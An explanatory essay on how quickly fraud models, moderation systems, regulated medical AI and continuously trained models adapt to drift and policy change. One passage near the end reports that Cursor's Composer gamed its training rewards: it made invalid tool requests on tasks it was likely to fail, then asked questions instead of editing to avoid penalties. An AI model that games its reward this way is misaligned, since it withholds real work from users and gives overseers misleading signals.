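*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are late from labels that are missing because of the model's decisions. Waiting longer helps only with late labels.

When the model scores payments from a new scheme as safe, analysts don't check them, so the model gets no quick labels to correct its scores. Analysts and the model then both depend on customers to notice the charges. If a customer overlooks one, the bank records the payment as genuine, and the next round of training makes the model more likely to score similar payments as safe.

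Blocked payments leave a different gap because they never get labels. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe eBay training data with 3.91 million blocked payments and 2.06 million labeled approved ones. They had a language model write the reward used to train the fraud model. The reward uses the real outcome for approved payments. For blocked ones, it relies mainly on the score from eBay's newest risk model, adjusted for the type of buyer.

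The researchers trained their system on payments from February 2026 and tested it on payments from April to July. When each system was set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 55% of the money their system blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50% for a version trained only on approved payments and 47% for eBay's existing model. This is a real gain, but the reward uses a risk model's score rather than an actual outcome, so if the newest risk model misjudges a type of payment, the reward may repeat the mistake. The researchers also used labels as they stood on 1 September, which gave the February payments about six months to collect disputes. A company training a model for use in April would have had two months at most.

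A bank could find out what its model misses by checking some payments at random. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends a version of this for insurance claims, in which investigators usually choose the riskiest claims but sometimes safe-looking ones. For card fraud, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, in their earlier *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, say companies would not accept so many checks on uninteresting payments. With 0.24% of payments fraudulent, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every four days, while the combined system's 100 daily alerts found about 37 fraudulent cards a day.

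Random checks are also a poor way to discover a small scheme. If a bank makes 10 of its 100 daily checks at random, it will find a payment from the 50-payment scheme about once a year. For the bank to expect to find even one within 30 days, before the disputes arrive, the scheme would have to involve more than 600 payments a day, which is more than all the fraud in the 2014–15 data.

They are more useful for measuring how much fraud gets through overall. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past labels alone can't show how risky a model's decisions are today. The same history is consistent with every payment approved since the last label being genuine, and with every one being fraudulent. A bank therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change, and allow for more change the older its evidence is.

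Suppose a bank wants to be 95% sure that less than 1% of the payments it approves automatically are fraudulent. If nothing changes, Deng's method in its simplest form requires 299 random checks that find no fraud. If the fraud rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week and the checks are 5 weeks old on average, the bank has to allow for a rise of half a percentage point, and it needs 598 checks that find no fraud. If the checks are 10 weeks old on average, the possible rise takes up the whole 1%, so no number of checks is enough.

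Deng tested the method with simulated checks on three sets of financial data. Even with no allowance for change, analysts had to review between 24% and 46% of cases. Too few checks delayed automation, and too many took up the time automation was supposed to save.

Analysts can also look for new schemes without waiting for labels. *FRAUDGUESS* (2025) describes a tool that shows them small, suspicious clusters of activity and helps them investigate. The tool revealed three new types of behaviour, one of them very suspicious. But according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a monitoring system without labels can detect only changes in the inputs. Such a system would miss fraudulent payments that look like normal traffic.

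The operator of a payment system sees transactions between many banks, so it may detect activity that one bank can't see. BIS's *Project Hertha* used simulated payments to test whether an operator could help banks find criminal accounts. With its help, banks found 12% more of these accounts, and 26% more when the behaviour hadn't appeared before. Operators alone found 39% of the accounts and banks alone found 44%, so the benefit came from combining the two. Methods that learned without labels were far less effective, according to BIS.

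### How fast models age

Published figures on retraining vary a lot and come mostly from individual companies and researchers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe retraining every night. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an online-shopping system that starts retraining when the seven-day average of its main performance measure falls 5% below its stable level. *ChequeMark* (2026), on fraudulent cheque deposits, proposes the same 5% threshold for a 30-day average, after which retraining would need approval and would use 12 months of labelled data. A scheme that began a month before retraining would appear in only about a twelfth of those 12 months. The developers had not yet deployed any system for retraining.

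In one case reported in *SHERLOCK*, the model's performance rose for about seven days after retraining began. Such measurements of recovery in actual use are rare, but this one leaves out the time before performance had fallen far enough to start the retraining. Human experts supplied the new training cases, so the seven days reflect the combined speed of people and the model.

Retraining often achieves little if the labels are old. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues delayed the late labels by 15 days, a model that they never updated found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in the 2014–15 data. One that they retrained every day on late labels found 24, and the combined system found 38. In the earlier data, the figures were 20, 24 and 38. (One sentence in the paper has the frozen model doing better than the retrained one, but the results show the reverse.)

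*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud model over four successive periods without retraining it. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher in each period, but their scores also fell. The model retrained for the third period had the best score in the first, so retrained models didn't do better only because they were more up to date.

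Month-to-month figures can make a model's ageing look much worse than it is. When eBay's existing model was set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 61% of the money it blocked in April 2026 was fraudulent, but only 19% in May. Qu and colleagues attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud and warn against comparing the months. An analyst's results would presumably have swung too, because fraud is harder to find when there is less of it or when it looks more ordinary.

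Knowing when to retrain is also hard. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by signs of trouble, using simulated data and real data on computer networks and loans. The old model stayed in use while its replacement trained. For models that learned only through retraining, the fixed schedule did better after both sudden and gradual changes. On the simulated data, it led by 8.6 percentage points after a sudden change and by 9.8 to 16 after a gradual one. The triggers often reacted to noise and used up the permitted retraining before the real change, or missed a gradual change. Triggered retraining did better only when old patterns kept returning.

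Dasari had also planned to use a public set of card-fraud data. In that set, 190 of the 428 features clearly changed between the first half and the second, but the model didn't reliably get worse. A bank that retrains whenever its traffic looks different may therefore be correcting a model that still works.

### Spotting a scheme before any labels arrive

A model may be able to catch a new scheme it has learned nothing about. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested this with 16,140 transactions from nine weeks at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fresh context in the form of each new transaction, up to 15 of the customer's most recent ones, and a summary of how quickly the transactions followed one another.

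In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds of a new kind. The language model caught about 79 more of them than a frozen standard fraud model, while a standard model with periodic retraining caught about 19 more than the frozen one. Labels arrived two weeks late, so none of the systems could learn from the attack while it was happening, but the language model could still detect that the payments didn't fit the customers' recent behaviour. It blocked slightly more payments overall than the standard models, but its lead remained when the researchers equalised the number of blocked payments.

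On 55 frauds involving large amounts, though, the language model caught about 9 fewer than the frozen model. Tan and colleagues added a weekly review, in which a language model studied confirmed mistakes and proposed new rules. A separate program accepted a rule only if enough past cases supported it, and the rules could change only borderline decisions. The full system caught about 6 more of the large frauds than the frozen model.

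Without those safeguards, the language models overreacted to their mistakes. When they kept prose notes on past errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 15% of all transactions and GPT-5.4 blocked 41%, although only 5% were fraudulent. An analyst who has just missed several frauds may also become too suspicious, but the study did not compare the models with human analysts.

An analyst with the same 15 transactions might have noticed the attack too, but the language model took about 1.4 seconds per transaction and could check far more than an analyst could. A standard model takes less than a tenth of a second, so Tan and colleagues propose using the language model only for cases that a standard model flags as risky or unclear. The results come from one attack at one company. Several newer language models did worse on the same data, so a model that is better in general may not be better at detecting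 fraud.

### When the opponents use AI

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the tools work faster than unaided human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and for now the attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect. The NCSC was describing break-ins to computer networks, and its findings may not apply to payment fraud.

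If fraudsters use AI to make payments faster, the speed will be a problem for human review. Analysts who check 100 cards in an eight-hour day check about 12 an hour. Suppose fraudsters make 1,500 payments in one hour instead of spreading them over a month. The analysts can check fewer than 1% of them before the attack ends, and retraining the detection model that night would be too late to stop it. The analysts could still write a rule after the first few cases, if someone is on duty and allowed to activate it.

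Some of the investigation could be automated. *FAA Framework* (2025) uses a language model to gather and document evidence, partly because analysts get tired of so many alerts. But asking the cardholder is still the quickest way to get a reliable label, and the cardholder may not answer the phone for hours.

A trained model has less trouble with a fast attack of a familiar kind, because the patterns it learned still hold and it can score every payment almost at once. The bank may only have to adjust the threshold for blocking. For example, if a certain score used to mean a 10% chance of fraud, and frauds with that score become five times as common while the number of genuine payments stays the same, the chance rises to about 36%. The attack's speed can also help the bank, since 1,500 similar payments in an hour stand out more than 50 a day.

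Familiar attacks could still delay the discovery of new ones. If hundreds of well-known frauds fill the top of the alert list every day, analysts don't get to the one payment from a new scheme that they would otherwise have reviewed. The model then also loses its quick labels for that scheme. A bank can reduce this problem by letting the model block obvious cases and having analysts review uncertain ones, but it then gets no labels for the blocked payments.

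Attackers may also benefit from AI sooner than defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an NCSC official warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The finding that attacks are not novel may not last. By December, the NCSC had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. If fraudsters began to replace their schemes faster than disputes came in, late labels would be of little use. The bank would then depend on its analysts' daily checks and on models that detect payments that don't fit a customer's habits.

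## Content moderation and regulated models: how fast a revision reaches use

A fraud analyst who recognises a new scheme can often write a rule the same day. By contrast, a content moderator may have to apply a policy they know is out of date until the platform changes it, and a company may need a regulator's approval to correct a model it sells to hospitals. In such cases, recovery time includes the time it takes to agree on a change, test it and put it into use.

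### Three routes for one policy change

Suppose a platform bans posts that mock men or women as a group, then decides to allow jokes people make about their own sex. Whether people or machines will apply the rule, somebody first has to write the exception and settle awkward cases, such as a man who reposts a woman's joke about women.

If people will apply the exception, the platform then trains its moderators and checks samples of their decisions. If the moderators work at several sites, the platform also has to make sure they all interpret the exception the same way. If one site removes 70% of borderline posts and another removes 65%, the platform needs about 700 decisions on such posts from each site before the gap is twice its standard error.

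A classifier trained to go straight from a post to a policy label needs retraining for every new policy, according to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026). Some moderators must first learn the exception and apply it to a collection of posts. Engineers then retrain the classifier on those labels and test it.

A language model can receive the revised policy along with the next post. The platform only has to test whether the model applies the policy as intended.

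In a hypothetical case, drafting takes 20 days, training 1,000 moderators takes 10 days at 100 a day, and testing a language model takes 1 day. The model applies the exception from day 21 and the last moderators from day 30. The final step is ten times as fast for the model, but the whole process takes only 30% less time. If the model also needs a 30-day outside review that the moderators don't, it starts on day 51, three weeks after the last moderators.

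### From months to hours

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) said a language model could shorten the cycle of policy changes "from months to hours". Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the guideline and rewrite the unclear parts. They repeat this until they are satisfied. The platform can also use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model.

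This is a company's claim about its own product, and the post gives no timed example. The claim is still plausible, because the method speeds up drafting, the longest step in the example above. A badly worded exception would confuse moderators too, but the platform might find out only weeks later, when it checked their decisions. However, the model can't decide what the platform should allow, and the experts' labels remain the standard for judging its answers.

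OpenAI also found that GPT-4 was less effective than experienced moderators but better than lightly trained ones, according to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*. Just after a policy changes, even experienced moderators have had little training in the new part, but they still know the rest of the policy and the slang. OpenAI's comparison therefore doesn't show whether they or GPT-4 would do better at that point.

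### Following a policy on first reading

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a written policy as input and label content under it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for an internal model built for this work.

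*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends OpenAI's new models where a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier, or where label quality matters more than speed. The first condition describes the days after a rule change fairly well. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models.

Having a model read the policy for every post is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal model checks. This could bring back the old delay, because if a platform bans a new kind of abuse and the small classifiers still treat it as harmless, those posts never reach the model that applies the new policy.

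*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Models were given 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three policies, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The first policy contains about 16 rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules that use invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set of broken rules.

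| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are, because one mistake among 33 rules spoils the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues also report how far each model's set of broken rules differed from the right one. From those figures, GPT-5.5 seems to have judged about 96% of individual rules correctly under the first two kinds of policy. The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% may therefore come mostly from the longer list. With invented concepts, GPT-5.5 judged somewhere between 91% and 94% of rules correctly, which is a real decline. (A model that reported no violations at all would have been right on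 about 79% of those rules.)

In the last row, gpt-oss-safeguard did far better when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already sorted out. This suggests a practical remedy, though it takes more computation because the model has to answer once for every rule. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5, mainly on the invented concepts.

Few platforms rewrite their policies in invented concepts, so the third test exaggerates the difficulty of an ordinary revision. The second test is more like an ordinary revision, because many revisions add an exception. Models often made mistakes in that test by relying on one phrase that seemed to trigger an exception and missing other details that ruled it out. Newer models are now available and may do better. The study did not compare the models with moderators reading the same policies for the first time, and people could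 easily lose track of 33 unfamiliar rules too.

### One revision, 10,000 new labels

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, studied a policy change on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. Twenty expert moderators sorted 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. A policy revision with new exemptions then changed the right label for 10,000 of the posts. The posts stayed the same, so this is an example of concept drift with a known cause.

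The researchers compared several ways of applying the policy. Their own system, CaseLaw, works a little like a court that follows precedent. One model reduces a post to a fixed set of fields, such as its topic, main claim and most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of labelled cases, and each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label. When the policy changes, people update the labels in the library without changing the models.

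The table shows the share of posts that each system put at the right level, averaged over the four levels.

| System | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the policy | 50% | 46% |
| Language model with a fixed set of examples | 65% | 54% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77% | 66% |
| Trained model that also looks up examples | 79% | 66% |
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% |

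The model that only read the policy lost just 4 points, but it was the least accurate before and after the change. The trained model lost 11 points but was still 20 points more accurate than that model afterward.

The trained model probably hadn't learned the new labels. If a model is right on 77% of posts and a fifth of the labels then change, it will still be right on about 61% of all posts, plus one or two percent where an old mistake happens to match the new label. The trained model scored 66%, not far above that. The comparison is therefore mostly between an updated library and an outdated model, and retraining might have recovered much of the model's loss.

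Lu and colleagues' "training-free" method still requires people to relabel cases. The library holds 40,000 cases. If a moderator needs a minute for each, 20 moderators would take about four working days to go through them all. If they could pick out only those affected by the exemptions, perhaps 8,000, they would finish in less than a day. Engineers could use the same labels to retrain the other model, so CaseLaw saves the training and testing time but not the moderators' time.

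CaseLaw was also meant to make decisions more consistent. Copies of a language model can disagree, and even a single copy can give different answers to the same post. When GPT-6.1 Sol summarised each post five times for CaseLaw, the five most similar cases changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of the rest. Overall accuracy barely changed, but users might still object if a post was allowed one day and removed the next.

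This study used the moderators' labels as the right answers, so it can't measure how long the moderators took to learn the exemptions or how many mistakes they made at first. Before replacing its moderators on grounds of speed, a platform would need to compare trained moderators with models in the days after the same revision.

Revising the policy text also doesn't help when only the language has changed. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a language model judges posts by "a warped mirror of past language" rather than by how a community speaks now. A moderator who belongs to the community may already know a new slur that is missing from the model's training data.

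### Medical software: permission in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before companies may sell them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency's system rests on the assumption that a device will stay largely unchanged during use. A company generally has to resubmit a device to change it significantly. Even if retraining takes one night, hospitals may keep using the old version for much longer.

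In 2022, Congress allowed companies to include a *predetermined change control plan* in their first application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI first became final in December 2024, as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers when a change still needs a new submission. These hypothetical examples come from the 2024 version:

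| Product and planned change | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor: retrain to reduce false alarms | Fewer false alarms, with detection of emergencies still within the agreed margin | Predicting emergencies before they begin |
| Skin-lesion software: support more phones and tablets | Two more phones whose cameras meet the agreed standard | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
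| Ventilator software: retrain for one group of patients | Retraining and testing as agreed | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example is the most relevant to concept drift. A reference standard is the agreed way of deciding the right answer. If new medical evidence changes that answer, the company may have to change the standard, in which case the plan no longer covers the update. These plans therefore suit changes a company can foresee, such as new equipment or more data from the same kind of patient. If a change is unexpected, the company may still have to return to the FDA.

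In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for software that updates automatically. A plan can allow anything from yearly to continuous updates, and it can allow different updates at different hospitals, which would help when conditions change only locally. But the FDA advises companies to list only a limited number of specific changes to the software, each of which they can test.

Few companies have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Some of the other companies may not have intended to update their models much. Final guidance also came out only near the end of 2024, so the figure may rise.

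A language model can adapt fastest by reading a new rule, but most of this market can't use that method yet. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 authorised AI devices were involved in 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Some faulty devices therefore pass the first review, which is a reason both to test updates carefully and to let companies correct mistakes quickly.

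### Banks have more freedom

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. Under the new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, which means checking its design and data and comparing its results with real outcomes. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validation is complete, provided it takes more care, for example by limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

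A bank whose fraud model has just stopped working could reasonably call that an urgent need. The guidance also sets no fixed schedule for checking later changes, so it doesn't rule out retraining every night. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance doesn't cover simple fixed rules that have no statistical theory behind them. An analyst's rule blocking gift-card purchases above $500 from new accounts therefore doesn't count as a "model", but a retrained fraud model does. As a result, the analyst's rule may reach customers first, even if the model could have learned the same pattern overnight. The size of this advantage depends on the bank, which may have its own approval process for rules.

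Generative AI and AI agents are also outside the guidance, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks have to decide for themselves what controls to apply. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of such systems, so more specific guidance may follow. For now, a cautious bank might take longer to approve a language model than an ordinary model, because the regulators haven't said how much checking is enough.

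### The seventeen years

Doctors need no marketing approval to change how they treat a patient, yet people often say that research takes 17 years to reach routine care. The figure comes from Balas and Boren (2000), who added up the average delays between a study's submission and its use in practice. The last stage, in which doctors take up a treatment that reviews and textbooks already describe, took roughly nine of those years.

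Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, point out that studies measure this delay between different events, so their results are hard to compare. The choice of events matters as much here as it did for recovery time. Measuring from the first promising experiment includes years when doctors would have been wrong to change their practice. An average also hides large differences between treatments.

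Most of the delay before the last stage, uptake, would affect a machine as well. A model can read a new trial the day it appears, but it still has to wait for researchers to finish the trial. The fair comparison is between the roughly nine years of uptake and the time it takes to update medical software and get hospitals to use it. If patients benefit only when doctors follow the software's advice, some of the human delay remains.

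People can also adopt changes much faster than the average suggests. In June 2020, British researchers announced that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill Covid patients, and the National Health Service began recommending it the same day. The drug was familiar and in stock, the result was clear and the need was obvious. When doctors take years to adopt something, the reason may be cost, doubt about the evidence or a lack of equipment, not just reluctance to change old habits.

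### A new version every five hours

At the other extreme, some companies train their models on user feedback throughout the day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its programming model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests whether the new version has become worse and, if it hasn't, releases it.

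In a test with users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These improvements in ordinary use don't show how quickly the model would recover if, say, a popular programming library changed overnight, but a five-hour cycle would at least let it start learning from the new cases that day.

This is possible because users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, and a bad edit usually does little harm, as a programmer can reject or undo it. Both conditions hold less well for card fraud. If a bank released a fraud model every five hours and disputes took 30 days, it would release 144 versions before it had the disputes from the first. It could still train the later versions on analysts' quick checks, but it couldn't tell from disputes whether any of those versions was an improvement.

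Jackson and colleagues expect their own feedback to become slower. As programming agents take on longer tasks, users may return only every few hours to judge a finished piece of work, which would give the model less frequent but clearer feedback.

Fast learning from users can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the rewards. A moderation model trained to avoid complaints might similarly learn to leave difficult posts alone.

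A platform can limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a small share of cases first, but this makes the fault harder to notice. Suppose a platform reviews a million posts a day, and an update wrongly removes an extra 2% of them. That is 5,000 posts in six hours. If one in ten affected users appeals, the platform gets 500 extra appeals and will probably notice. If it tries the update on only 1% of posts, it wrongly removes 50 in the same time and gets 5 extra appeals, which could easily be random variation.

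A longer review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the old model does in the meantime. Suppose an outdated medical model misses 10 more cases a day than its replacement would, and a review takes 30 days. Delaying a good update then leads to 300 more missed cases. If one update in 20 is bad and the review always catches it, delaying the other 19 leads to 5,700 more missed cases. The review is worthwhile only if the bad update would have done more harm than that. One bad suggestion in a code editor is unlikely to do that much harm, but a faulty update to software that reads scans in hundreds of hospitals might, especially if nobody learned of the missed cases for months.
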